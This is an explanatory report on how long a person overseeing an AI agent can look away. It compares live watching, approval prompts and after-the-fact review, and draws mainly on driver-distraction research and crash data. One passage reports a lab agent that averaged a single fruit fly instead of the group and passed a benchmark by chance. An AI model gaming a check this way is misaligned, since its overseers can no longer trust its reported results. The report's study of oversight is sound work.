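# How long a human overseer can look away from an acting AI agent

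## What overseeing an agent involves and what counts as looking away

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out in software, for example by clicking, running commands or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it acts through whatever accounts, files and programs its user has opened to it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an agent as a language model that interprets the goal and makes a plan, and an action layer that executes the plan through tools and connected services. The model can misread the goal, and a sound plan can go wrong in execution. A small early mistake can also grow as later steps build on it, until it is difficult or impossible to undo.

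*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. The overseer is the person expected to notice and stop an agent's mistakes while it works. With most consumer products and coding tools, that person is the user, who often wanted an agent because they have other things to do. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" and could interrupt or stop a task at any point, but a user who is away answering the door can't do either.

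Overseers also can't easily plan around an agent's working time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One said that a job might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

### One inbox, action by action

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents operate ordinary screens in a loop. The agent takes in a screenshot, infers the next action from it, carries out that action and starts again from the new screen. Suppose a freelance translator asks such an agent to clear her inbox. She wants it to file the receipts, delete the newsletters and write to Anna, a client, to move Thursday's call.

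The agent opens the mail program and reads the subject lines. It opens a train receipt and moves it to a folder, then opens and deletes two newsletters. The next message is a quarterly letter from her accountant with a tax form attached. A banner across the top makes it look like a newsletter, and the agent deletes it too. Then it starts a new email about the call. Her address book has two clients called Anna, and the agent picks the wrong one. It types a friendly line about Friday at ten, attaches the revised quote for the job and presses Send.

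She can repair the first mistake by dragging the accountant's letter out of the trash folder this evening, if she notices it is gone. The second is an irreversible action, one whose effect nobody can reasonably undo, because a different client now has the quote. The wrong address was on the screen from when the agent filled it in until it pressed Send, so a person who was looking at that line and thinking about it could have stopped the run.

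### Watching, approving, reviewing

The translator could have overseen this job by watching it live, by approving actions before the agent took them, or by reviewing the work afterwards. Researchers also categorize oversight in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work, two of which, configuring the agent and planning with it, happen before it starts. Passi and Singh treat approval partly as a form of monitoring and partly as something a user sets up in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review separately, alongside oversight assisted by other AI systems. For a question about lapses, it helps to sort kinds of oversight by what the agent does while the person is away.

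If she is watching live, the agent carries on even when she looks away. If she reads a text message while it fills in the address, she has no oversight of that action, however closely she followed the previous twenty. A brief lapse damages live watching more directly than it does other forms of oversight.

With approval, the agent waits. An approval prompt is a request that the person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. If one appears at Send while the translator is in the kitchen, Anna hears about Friday a little late and nothing worse happens. This protects her only for the actions that trigger a prompt, though. If deletion needs no permission, the accountant's letter goes into the trash while she is making tea. What the prompt shows also matters. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an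 error in a low-level detail, and "write to Anna about Thursday" is a perfectly good plan. (Clicking Allow without reading is a different failure, and the person commits it while present.)

Review starts once the agent has finished, so it hardly matters whether she was looking during the run. She can read the record at any time and take breaks. Sometimes review is enough. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly as a stand-in for all of them and, by chance, produced figures close enough to pass the benchmark. The team found the shortcut when they went back over how the agent had reached its answer. The late discovery did no lasting damage, since the team could reject the result and run the analysis again. In the translator's case, a review would also turn up the deleted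 tax form and, in the Sent folder, the email to the wrong Anna.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because errors can be serious or irreversible and people miss some of them when they check only the output. That seems right for the email but hard to justify for the receipts. A single job may well mix all three forms of oversight, with the user answering prompts for a few actions, half-watching the screen for the rest, and looking at the result. If the user's attention lapses, no one is overseeing the actions that were left to watching alone.

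### Glances, lapses and secondary tasks

A glance is one continuous period of looking at one place, such as a phone or the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines a glance's duration in its *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* as the time the eyes take to move to the target plus the time they rest on it. The time they take to move away counts toward the next glance. A driver who looks down at a phone and up again therefore loses sight of the road for slightly longer than the recorded glance at the phone.

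A secondary task is anything a person does alongside the task they are responsible for supervising or controlling. NHTSA's definition is narrower and covers only a driver's use of devices in the car. The word "secondary" can mislead when applied to work with agents, because the secondary task is often the person's real work, such as translating. Chang and colleagues used the labels the other way round in their experiment, calling the arithmetic that participants did themselves the primary task and the spreadsheet that the agent was filling in the secondary one. In this report, supervising the agent is the primary task because the person is responsible for the agent, even if they care more about their other work.

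A lapse is a period in which the overseer is not attending to the agent, whether or not their eyes are on the screen. One lapse can include many glances at other things, such as a phone or a window, and even a glance at the agent if the overseer takes nothing in.

### Eyes on the screen, mind elsewhere

The definition of a lapse includes that last clause because people can look at something without paying attention to it. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, a methods guide for researchers, warns against assuming that gaze and attention coincide, though they may often do so. It also describes work on mindless reading, in which the eyes keep moving along the lines while the mind wanders. The results suggest that attention leaves the page gradually, so a lapse need not have a clear beginning.

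Drivers talking on the phone can look at something without taking it in. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, describe an experiment by Strayer and colleagues in which people drove a simulator with and without a phone conversation. They were equally likely to look at roadside billboards in both conditions, but in a surprise memory test afterwards they were worse at recognising the billboards they had passed while talking. According to *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior*, experiments have found that drivers respond more slowly to what they see around them with hands-free phones as well as hand-held ones.

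Something similar may happen with agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that, in some of the tasks, produced a plausible defect the automatic checks did not catch. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye-tracking glasses did not reliably show who was checking the work. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), so someone who has stopped typing may be thinking harder about the task.

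I would not read all 43 failures as wandering attention, and neither should anyone else.

Skill also mattered. Beginners caught about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, and a beginner can concentrate fully on a fault without recognising it. The participants were also judging code that the agent had already written, which is easier to do at one's own pace than following a live run. Still, the study undercuts the idea that anyone looking at the screen is overseeing the agent. One person whom Pu and colleagues interviewed described watching for a run to end and missing it anyway, "all the time".

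People can also take in information without looking directly at it. Drivers, for example, use peripheral vision as well as the spot they are looking at (Cvahte Ojstersek and Topolsek, 2019, *Eye tracking use in researching driver distraction*). Some people keep AI agents in view in a similar way while they do something else. Chang and colleagues spoke to people who kept AI tools on a second monitor or in half of a split screen, and a participant in the study by Pu and colleagues picked up a phone rather than opening another browser tab, so that the agent would stay visible. From the edge of their vision, users can probably notice that an agent has stopped or that a red warning has appeared, but they are unlikely to see which Anna an email is addressed to.

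Most of the available measurements are of people's eyes, because cameras can record eyes. These measurements will miss lapses when people stare at the screen but think about something else, and they will count some people as inattentive when they are still keeping track.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from cars

Researchers have measured for decades how long drivers look away from the road. They were fitting drivers with eye-tracking equipment in the 1970s, and by 2019 Cvahte Ojstersek and Topolsek could gather 139 publications that used it to study distraction. Researchers can also study what drivers were doing before a crash. Dingus and colleagues, who recorded people's everyday driving, found that in 68.3% of crashes the driver had been distracted at some point in the six seconds beforehand, though estimating risk from this figure requires a comparison with uneventful driving.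 Regulators have used such work to set numbers that designers can test against, the best known being NHTSA's recommended limit of two seconds for a single look away from the road. Many drivers now supervise a machine, too. In a study by Morando and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when they drove manually and 64% of the time when the car controlled its own steering and speed. Jalal Eddine and colleagues then found, with 27 volunteers in a simulator, that people supervising such a system looked at more billboards and remembered more of them, so they were paying attention to the billboards as well as looking at them. Research on overseeing agents does not yet have this depth. The experiments by Dissanayake and by Chang had 36 and 30 participants, and the mistakes in them cost nobody any money. The comparison between driving and overseeing an agent is also weaker where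 the agent's mistakes become permanent much faster or slower than a driver's.

### A question about time

The translator needs to know whether she can return to the screen, understand what the agent is doing and stop it before the harm is permanent. To return, she has to look at the screen and refocus on the task. To understand, she has to work out which message the agent is writing and see that the address is wrong. To stop the agent, she has to find the stop button, and the agent may then take a moment to halt. All of this has to happen between the first visible sign of the mistake and the point at which nobody can undo it.

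Suppose the agent presses Send four seconds after it fills in the address. If the overseer looks down at her phone just before the address appears and looks up five seconds later, the email has gone. If the agent throws away the accountant's letter while she is looking at her phone, she can still have the tax form back by the evening, whether she looked away for five seconds or five minutes.

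## The two-second limit and other glance rules for drivers

A driver who looked at a phone for five seconds would break nearly every limit that regulators and safety bodies have set. The best known, NHTSA's two seconds, began as a measurement of how people tuned car radios in the 1980s, and the evidence connecting it to crashes came later. That history matters to designers of other systems, who may want to borrow the number because it is official and round.

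### Where the two seconds came from

In 1988 Thomas Rockwell published *Spare Visual Capacity in Driving Revisited*, a study of how long drivers look at things inside the car. According to NHTSA, glances at the radio in his data lasted 1.44 seconds on average, and 85% lasted 1.90 seconds or less. Traffic engineers often design for the 85th percentile, the value that 85% of cases do not exceed. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a US trade group, later rounded 1.90 up to 2.0 and made it the limit for one glance in its guidelines for dashboard devices. The limit therefore reflects what most drivers did with a familiar device, and no one had found that glances become dangerous at two seconds.

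In the same decade, Helmut Zwahlen and colleagues had people drive without watching the road, in a place where there was no traffic. They measured how far the car drifted sideways and estimated how likely it was to leave its lane. This ties the limit to a specific risk, but it doesn't account for others, such as hitting a car ahead that has braked.

For someone overseeing an AI agent, Rockwell's figure would correspond to how long people usually look at their phones. Zwahlen's would correspond to how far the agent gets in that time, which is much closer to what the translator needs to know.

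### What a dashboard task has to pass

NHTSA's 2013 guidelines are voluntary and cover the screens and controls that carmakers build into cars. They set limits on how long a driver can look away from the road to do a task, such as entering an address. NHTSA rules out some activities however short the glances are, including watching video unrelated to driving and reading or typing text messages. It recommends that carmakers lock any other task while the car is being driven unless the task passes a test.

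One version of the test uses a driving simulator. Twenty-four people take part, half of them women, with six in each of four age groups from 18 to over 55. Each of them follows another car along a straight road at 50 miles per hour and does the task once, while an eye tracker or a video camera records every look away from the road. At least 21 of the 24 have to meet each of these conditions:

- No more than 15% of the person's glances away from the road, rounded up, last longer than 2 seconds.
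- The person's average glance away from the road lasts 2 seconds or less.
- All the person's glances away from the road add up to 12 seconds or less.

The test is less strict than "the two-second rule" sounds. Richard Young, a professor who commented on the draft, pointed out that a driver could take a single glance of three to six seconds and still pass, and NHTSA agreed. For example, a driver who takes six one-second glances and one six-second glance would pass, because only one glance in seven is too long, the average is about 1.7 seconds, and the total is exactly 12 seconds. At 50 miles per hour, the car travels about 134 metres during the six-second glance. Three of the 24 people tested can do worse without changing the result.

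The other version needs no simulator. Participants wear goggles that alternate between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds until they finish the task, and they can keep working the controls while they can't see. Each person does the task five times. The task passes if the total clear time per trial averages 12 seconds (eight full looks) or less for at least 21 of the 24 participants. Chrysler objected that the goggles force people to take short glances, which real driving does not. The objection seems fair, because a pass shows that people can do the task in short looks, but not that they would do so in traffic.

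NHTSA first proposed a limit of nine seconds for the goggles. It assumed that a driver spends half a second of each two-second glance moving the eyes, so 12 seconds of looking away would give nine seconds of seeing. Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Driver Behavior During Visual-Manual Secondary Task Performance*, tried both versions on 72 people, who tuned a radio, entered a destination and dialled seven-digit and ten-digit phone numbers. All four tasks failed the nine-second limit, including radio tuning, NHTSA's example of an acceptable task. People also needed about as much clear time in the goggles as they spent looking away in the simulator, and NHTSA raised the limit to 12 seconds.

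The same experiment casts some doubt on how useful the two-second figure is. In the simulator, total time separated the four tasks, with radio tuning and seven-digit dialling under 12 seconds and the other two over, but the limits on average glance length and on the share of long glances did not. Age also made a large difference. Drivers aged 60 to 75 were the most likely to exceed the limits, and some found both versions of the test too demanding.

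### Twelve seconds of radio tuning

The 12-second limit also comes from radio tuning. NHTSA's principle is that no secondary task should distract a driver more than tuning a radio by hand, which people have long accepted as normal while driving. In one of its studies, 90 people tuned the radio of a Toyota Prius in a simulator, and the 85th percentile for total time looking away from the road was 11.97 seconds on the first attempt. In another, 43 people made 218 attempts on a test track, and the 85th percentile was 12.1 seconds.

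The carmakers' own guidelines allowed 20 seconds for what was supposed to be the same task. The Alliance had taken Rockwell's long glance of about two seconds and multiplied it by a high count of glances, about ten, from a 1987 study by Dingus. NHTSA objected that hardly anyone is at the high end of both, and that drivers who take longer glances may well need fewer of them. It reworked the old data by pairing a high value with an average one:

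- Dingus's average glance times his high count: 1.10 × 9.4 = 10.3 seconds
- Rockwell's average glance times the same count: 1.44 × 9.4 = 13.5 seconds
- Rockwell's long glance times Dingus's average count: 1.90 × 6.9 = 13.1 seconds

The three figures average 12.3 seconds, but they are more than three seconds apart, so the average is rough support at best. The direct measurements are better evidence. Still, the Alliance's method clearly overstated the time.

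Critics objected to the new limit from both sides. Toyota wanted evidence that going from 20 seconds to 12 would make driving safer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted NHTSA to promote only devices that add no measurable risk. NHTSA replied to those who wanted a stricter limit that driving is often monotonous, that some secondary tasks help keep drivers awake, and that a driver who can't use a navigation screen may fumble with a paper map instead. These are reasons to tolerate some distraction, but they don't explain why the limit should be 12 seconds. NHTSA conceded that researchers didn't generally agree on when distraction becomes unacceptable, so it chose a familiar task for comparison.

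Japanese carmakers' guidelines instead allow an average total glance time of eight seconds, which NHTSA estimates is about 10.5 seconds at the 85th percentile. The guidelines don't limit the length of a single glance, so in principle a task could pass with one eight-second glance.

The US total applies to only one task at a time, so a driver can finish a 12-second task and go straight on to another. NHTSA warns that a mildly distracting task, done often enough, can raise the risk as much as a more distracting one done rarely.

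### Stopping halfway through

Under the guidelines, the driver should also set the pace of a task and be able to stop at any moment, then resume at the same point or another sensible one. A device should never require an unbroken sequence of looking and pressing. It should keep what the driver has already entered and show where they left off. It may return to its starting screen after a while, but only if the function is unimportant and the driver can get back to the old screen with very little effort, such as four presses of one button.

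This part may be more useful for agents than the two-second limit, because it sets a requirement for whatever the person does instead of watching. Translating easily meets it, since the translator can leave a half-finished sentence in her document and return to it later. A phone call with a client does not, because the client is still talking. If she takes the call while the agent is writing to Anna, she will be slow to look back even if she means to, and a product that only counts seconds would treat the call and the document the same.

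### Evidence from crashes

The radio studies could not show whether long glances lead to crashes. For that, researchers turned to recordings of everyday driving.

In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with sensors and five small cameras each, then let the owners drive as usual for 12 to 13 months. They recorded 241 drivers over almost 43,000 hours and about two million miles. They captured only 82 crashes, many of them minor and 15 reported to the police, so they counted near-crashes too. To record more of both, they had recruited young drivers and people who drove a lot, so the sample does not represent drivers in general.

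Klauer and colleagues (2006) compared the six seconds around crashes and near-crashes with samples of ordinary driving. When drivers had looked away for more than two of the six seconds, the risk of a crash or near-crash was at least twice as high. NHTSA interpreted the effect below two seconds as minimal. This study is the main crash evidence behind the US limit, but it added up all the time the driver spent looking away within the six seconds, while the limit applies to each glance separately. In the study, two glances of 1.2 seconds counted the same as one of 2.4 seconds.

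A second analysis of the same recordings gave better support for a limit on single glances. Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan (2012), in *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?*, compared 24 algorithms for predicting crashes and near-crashes from where drivers were looking. The algorithms combined, in different ways, the length of the current glance, how much the driver had looked away earlier, and what the driver was looking at. Those that used the length of the current glance predicted risk better than those that used the history. Giving extra weight to long glances, or to glances at particular places, made little difference. If a similar pattern holds for agents, a product would do better to measure how long the user has been away this time than how attentive they have been over the past hour, but the driving results alone can't show that it holds.

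*Keep Your Eyes on the Road* (Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2014) found much the same in 42 newly licensed teenagers, followed through their first 18 months of driving. The odds of a crash or near-crash were 3.8 times as high when the longest glance at a secondary task exceeded two seconds, and 5.5 times as high when that glance was at a phone or other wireless device. The longest single glance also predicted risk better than the total time looking away. These drivers were inexperienced, so the figures may well be lower for adults.

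None of these results separates a glance on an empty highway from one in the middle of a turn. Han, Guo and Klauer (2023) tried to do this in *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration*, using more than 28,000 short clips from a later US driving study. They noted the longest glance away in six seconds of each clip. The table gives their odds ratios for all crashes except tyre strikes, relative to drivers in the same setting whose longest glance was two seconds or less.

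| Setting | Longest glance 2–3 s | Longest glance 3–4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highway without traffic signals | 2.5 | No estimate |
| All other roads | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| Other roads: straight stretch | 2.7 | 0 |
| Other roads: straight through an intersection | 4.9 | 54.7 |
| Other roads: turning at an intersection | 22.7 | No estimate |

Several of these numbers rest on too few cases to quote on their own. The figure for glances of three to four seconds on a straight stretch is zero because that group contained no crashes, which doesn't show that such glances prevent them. The 22.7 for turning depends on a single ordinary turn, since only 0.3% of about 316 ordinary turns included a glance of more than two seconds. Adding near-crashes to enlarge the sample lowered the figure for turning to 6.6 and the figures for all other roads to 2.9 and 7.4.

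The general pattern is easier to believe than the exact figures, since looking away for two to three seconds was riskiest during turns in both analyses. Drivers seem to know this, as they took long glances less often in ordinary turns (0.3%) than on straight stretches (1.1%).

An agent's work probably has moments, like intersections for a driver, when looking away is riskier. The translator risks very little by looking away for three seconds while her agent files receipts. If she does so after the agent fills in Anna's address and before it presses Send, she could miss her chance to stop the email. A single time limit for the whole job would be too strict for the receipts, too lax for the email, or possibly both.

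### When the car sounds an alarm

Dashboard guidelines influence a car's design, while newer rules require the car to monitor the driver and give a warning. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the requirement for a distraction-warning system has applied since 7 July 2024. Suppliers of driver-monitoring cameras usually give the regulation's limits for looking away as six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h. In March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules.

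A longer limit at low speed makes sense if the concern is how far the car travels while the driver looks away. A car covers about 83 metres in six seconds at 50 km/h, and about 97 metres in 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h. But slow roads also have most of the junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Han and colleagues recommend the opposite adjustment, with earlier warnings at intersections and on ordinary roads than on highways. The two approaches don't strictly contradict each other, because crashes at low speed tend to do less harm and an odds ratio doesn't measure harm. Still, a rule based only on speed will give a driver turning across a cycle lane more time to look away than a driver on an empty motorway.

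Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, rewards carmakers for systems that detect distraction. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols*, a summary by Seeing Machines, a company that sells such systems, gives the definitions Euro NCAP introduced in 2023. A "long distraction" is a single look away from the road of three seconds or more. A "short distraction" is a series of glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, with no look back at the road lasting as long as two seconds. The second definition covers drivers who keep glancing up from a phone, whom a limit on single glances would miss. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), carmakers declare how long a gaze off the road their system treats as a long distraction, and testers use that time.

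Why is the alarm set at three seconds or more when the design limit is two? Much of the answer is that people look away a lot without crashing. Han and colleagues estimated how often an alarm would sound during ordinary driving on roads other than highways:

| Alarm goes off after | Average time between alarms |
|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | 1 minute |
| 2.0 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 2.7 seconds | 11 minutes |
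| 3.0 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 3.5 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 3.7 seconds | 40 minutes |

A two-second alarm would go off about 20 times an hour for drivers who were not about to crash, and many of them would presumably learn to ignore it or look for a way to switch it off. The researchers suggested 2.7 and 3.7 seconds as possible settings because the odds ratios at intersections climbed more steeply beyond those points. Alarm rates depend heavily on who is driving and what the system counts as looking away. In the study that Seeing Machines summarises, glances of three seconds or more occurred only once every 1.1 hours. The company also reports that a system unable to tell a look at the mirror from a look at a phone could almost triple the number of alerts. Euro NCAP may withhold points for driver monitoring if its road test reveals serious problems with driver acceptance.

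A dashboard designer can aim for shorter glances than an alarm allows because exceeding the design limit doesn't set off a warning. If a task fails the US test, the designer can shorten a menu or lock it while the car is moving, and the driver may never notice. An alarm responds to one driver's glance as it happens, and by the time it sounds, the driver has been looking away for at least three seconds. The driver still has to look up, see what is happening and respond. Some cars then escalate if the driver stays inattentive.

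The difference matters to anyone choosing a time limit for overseeing agents. If a product pauses or warns after the user has looked away for three seconds, the agent will have run unwatched for at least that long before the product responds. The setting therefore doesn't show how long a user can safely look away.

The shorter limits don't mark a point below which looking away is safe, either. In the clips that Han and colleagues studied, leaving out tyre strikes, a glance of more than two seconds appeared in only 3.2% of crashes on highways without traffic signals and 10.9% of those on other roads. Most of the crashes involved no look away from the road, so these figures are weak evidence about the danger of short glances. For the odds ratios by road type, the comparison group included everyone whose longest glance was between zero and two seconds, so those ratios can't show whether a glance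 of 1.5 seconds is riskier than none. When the team tried a range of cut-offs and weighted the different kinds of crash, the odds ratios had already risen considerably at 1.6 seconds.

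## Why a short glance can still end in a crash

The danger of a glance away from the road depends on how long it lasts and how fast the situation changes during it. A driver who looks away for a second and a half may look back to find the road unchanged, or to find the car ahead braking close in front. Limits such as the two-second rule address only the length of the glance, which is all a dashboard designer can influence.

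### Forty metres at 90 km/h

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 40 metres apart. The driver behind looks down at a phone, and at that instant the car ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s², which is hard but well within what a car can do on a dry road. The car behind keeps its speed, so the gap shrinks by half the deceleration times the square of the time:

distance lost = ½ × 6 × t² = 3t²

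The distance the driver loses quadruples when the glance doubles in length, from 3 metres in one second to 12 metres in two, and it reaches 27 metres in three seconds.

After looking up, the driver still has to react. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier review, which estimated that people take about 0.7 seconds to brake for something they fully expect, 1.25 seconds for brake lights ahead and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. The paper's own analysis of recorded crashes and near-crashes suggests that there is no fixed reaction time. Drivers typically started braking less than a second after the car ahead began to grow in their view at a certain rate, and they reacted faster when the situation was more urgent.

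The table assumes one second between looking up and braking. Each collision speed is the difference between the two cars' speeds when they touch.

| Length of glance | Gap when the driver looks up | Driver then brakes at 6 m/s² | Driver then brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glance | 40 m | Stops 15 m behind | Stops 28 m behind |
| 0.5 s | 39 m | Stops 2.5 m behind | Stops 15.5 m behind |
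| 1 s | 37 m | Hits at 11 m/s | Stops 3 m behind |
| 2 s | 28 m | Hits at 18 m/s | Hits at 16 m/s |
| 3 s | 13 m | Hits at 22 m/s | Hits at 22 m/s |

With the three-second glance, the driver hits the car ahead about two-thirds of a second after looking up, before touching the brake. Even the one-second glance, half of what the US guidelines allow, ends in a crash if the driver brakes only as hard as the car ahead.

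The reason is simple. Two cars that brake equally hard from the same speed need the same distance to stop, so the driver behind can use up only the gap between them. At 25 metres per second, 40 metres lasts 1.6 seconds, and the glance and the reaction have to fit into that time:

glance + reaction time ≤ gap ÷ speed

With a one-second reaction, that leaves 0.6 seconds for the glance. Braking at 8 m/s² stretches it to about 1.1 seconds.

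If the car ahead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and everything else stays the same, the driver could look away for four seconds, take another second to react, brake at 6 m/s² and still miss it by 2.5 metres. So a driver can avoid a crash after a four-second glance when the car ahead brakes gently, but crash after a one-second glance when it brakes harder.

The example is harsh because the car ahead starts braking just as the glance begins, and the driver sees nothing out of the corner of an eye. Most glances don't coincide with a hazard, and those that do can begin well before it appears.

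### Rear-end crashes on camera

*Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) looked for this pattern in real crashes. The recordings came from SHRP 2, a US research programme in which more than 3,000 volunteers in six states drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors, most of them for one to two years. The full set covers about 50 million miles, but it was only 20% to 30% complete when the team took its sample. According to Markkula and colleagues, the sample contained 46 rear-end crashes and 211 near-crashes. The team compared these with stretches of ordinary driving, some by the same drivers and some chosen at random.

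Most of the crashes involved a glance of less than two seconds. Victor and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the driver looked away just before the gap started to close and looked back too late to avoid the crash. They call this a "perfect mismatch" between the length of the last glance and how fast the situation changed. Some crashes combined a short glance with a gap that closed quickly, and others combined a long glance with a gap that closed slowly, much as in the example.

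Some crashes don't fit this pattern. In another group, the driver looked away when the gap was already closing, often because something made the car ahead hard to see. Four drivers who crashed had watched the road for the entire last 12 seconds. The team did not study such cases systematically, but suspects wrong expectations, small gaps or poor braking.

A four-second glance is more dangerous than a one-second glance because it is more likely to coincide with sudden braking and leaves less room to recover. But drivers take far more short glances than long ones, so short ones turn up in more crashes. A rule that eliminated every glance above two seconds would therefore have left most of the glances behind these crashes in place. Truck drivers may have the same problem. The FMCSA, the US regulator for trucks and buses, describes a study that linked even glances of less than a second to crashes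 and other dangerous events.

Timing mattered a great deal. The team first repeated the six-second analysis from the 100-Car study, and looking away for more than two seconds in total again roughly doubled the odds of a crash (an odds ratio of 2.1). They then analyzed only the two seconds around the moment when the brake lights ahead came on. Looking away for all of that time, compared with none of it, gave an odds ratio of 9.3 for crashes. The two ratios use different scales, and both are uncertain because there were only 46 crashes, so they don't show that timing matters four times as much as length. But the odds ratio was highest for the window closest to the event, which is what a mismatch would produce.

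### Three numbers to describe a glance

To predict crashes and near-crashes, Victor and colleagues tried many ways of describing where a driver had been looking. The best one combined three measures:

- the share of time the driver looked away between three seconds and one second before the crash, or before the closest approach in a near-crash
- the average length of the driver's glances away over the last 12 seconds
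- an estimate of how uncertain the driver had become about the road over the same 12 seconds.

The first measure, the share of those two seconds a driver spent looking away, predicted nearly as well on its own. The odds of a crash or near-crash were 5.9 times as high for drivers who looked away the whole time as for drivers who watched the road throughout. Adding the share from earlier two-second windows did not improve the prediction enough to justify including it.

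That result fits poorly with NHTSA's limit of 12 seconds in total for a task, because it suggests that accumulated time looking away is not a separate danger. But the team did not set out to test the limit, and points out that a driver who looks away for longer in total has more chances to be unlucky. The total therefore seems best read as a measure of how often the driver was exposed to risk. A driver who looks up after 11 seconds of short glances is not necessarily in a worse position than one who has taken a single short glance.

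Drivers talking on a phone had about a tenth of the usual odds of a crash or near-crash, and none of the crashes happened during a call. They looked away from the road ahead about as much as other drivers, a little over 20% of the time, but they looked mostly at mirrors and through the side of the windscreen, and hardly ever at objects in the car. Victor and colleagues think that glances of this kind are better timed to the traffic, so they are less likely to happen just as another car suddenly brakes. If so, two people can look away for the same amount of time and face very different risks.

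Like the team, I would be careful with that result, because it rests on few calls and a conversation may well do more harm at a red light than behind another car. Rear-end collisions make up about 29% of crashes, and those in the sample were mostly minor. The team expects more severe crashes to include more of the rare cases in which a driver takes a long glance away while closing fast on the car ahead, so short glances may account for a smaller share of road deaths than of minor crashes.

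### Leaving enough room to be wrong

Drivers can't know what will happen during a glance, so Victor and colleagues conclude that looking away is perfectly safe only if the driver has left enough margin for a sudden change. For a car following another, that margin is mostly the headway, the time the car behind would take to cover the gap. Drivers in the sample almost never crashed if their headway was more than two seconds when the last glance began.

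At 25 metres per second, a two-second headway is 50 metres. In the worked example, a one-second reaction would leave one second of that headway for the glance. The real drivers did better than this, presumably because the car ahead rarely brakes to a standstill in the first instant of a glance. But many kept shorter gaps, and they did not seem to widen them much before looking away.

So what happens on the road matters, as well as where the driver looks. The team recommends cruise control that keeps a longer gap, and cars that brake by themselves, because both give the driver more room without requiring shorter glances. Similarly, the translator could look away for longer if her agent waited before sending each email. How long she has without that wait is a separate calculation.

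### When people look back

Drivers don't look away at random, or there would be many more crashes. *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues, 1967) proposed a simple account of how they decide when to look back. Between looks at the road, a driver becomes less and less certain where the car is in its lane and whether anything is in the way. When this uncertainty passes a threshold, the driver looks again.

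Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, give a simplified version as a formula:

D × V × t = U

D is the number of things per metre of road that the driver has to keep track of, such as signs, bends and other cars. V is the speed, t is the time without looking, and U is the most uncertainty the driver will tolerate. Rearranged, the formula predicts how long the driver will look away:

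t = U ÷ (D × V)

If the speed doubles, or the road becomes twice as busy, the driver should look back after half the time.

Senders and his colleagues tested their account by having people drive on an interstate highway and a racetrack while wearing a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. They varied either the speed or how long the visor stayed shut. From these data, Kujala's team calculated that one driver could cover about 30 metres of the interstate without seeing it, whatever the speed. That takes two seconds at 15 metres per second and 1.2 seconds at 25. Between these blind stretches, a half-second look was enough for an experienced driver to keep control on those roads.

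Some of those tests fixed the speed, but drivers normally choose their own. Kujala and colleagues therefore let 97 people in a simulator choose both their speed and how long they drove without looking. The distance they covered without looking changed with the demands of the road, while the time changed much less. People seem to manage uncertainty partly by slowing down, but someone watching an agent usually can't slow it down.

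The same experiment gives a reason to doubt people's judgment of how long they can look away. Experienced drivers stayed in their lane better than inexperienced ones over similar blind distances, but the two groups chose similar distances, so the inexperienced drivers apparently didn't allow for their lack of skill.

Victor's team used a different version of the model for their third measure. In this version, uncertainty rises towards a maximum of 1 while the driver looks away and takes several seconds to fall back towards zero while the driver looks at the road. A driver who looks up briefly between two lines of a text message therefore starts the next glance away with some uncertainty left over. The team chose the rates of rise and fall by judgement and did not fit them to the data, so the measure might predict crashes better if the rates were tuned.

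A threshold alone doesn't explain why people look away. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) describes a computer model that adds a preference for the secondary task. The simulated driver prefers to look at the phone, becomes uncertain about the road while doing so, and looks back when the need to resolve that uncertainty outweighs the preference. On this view, drivers on the same stretch of road should look longer at a more absorbing message.

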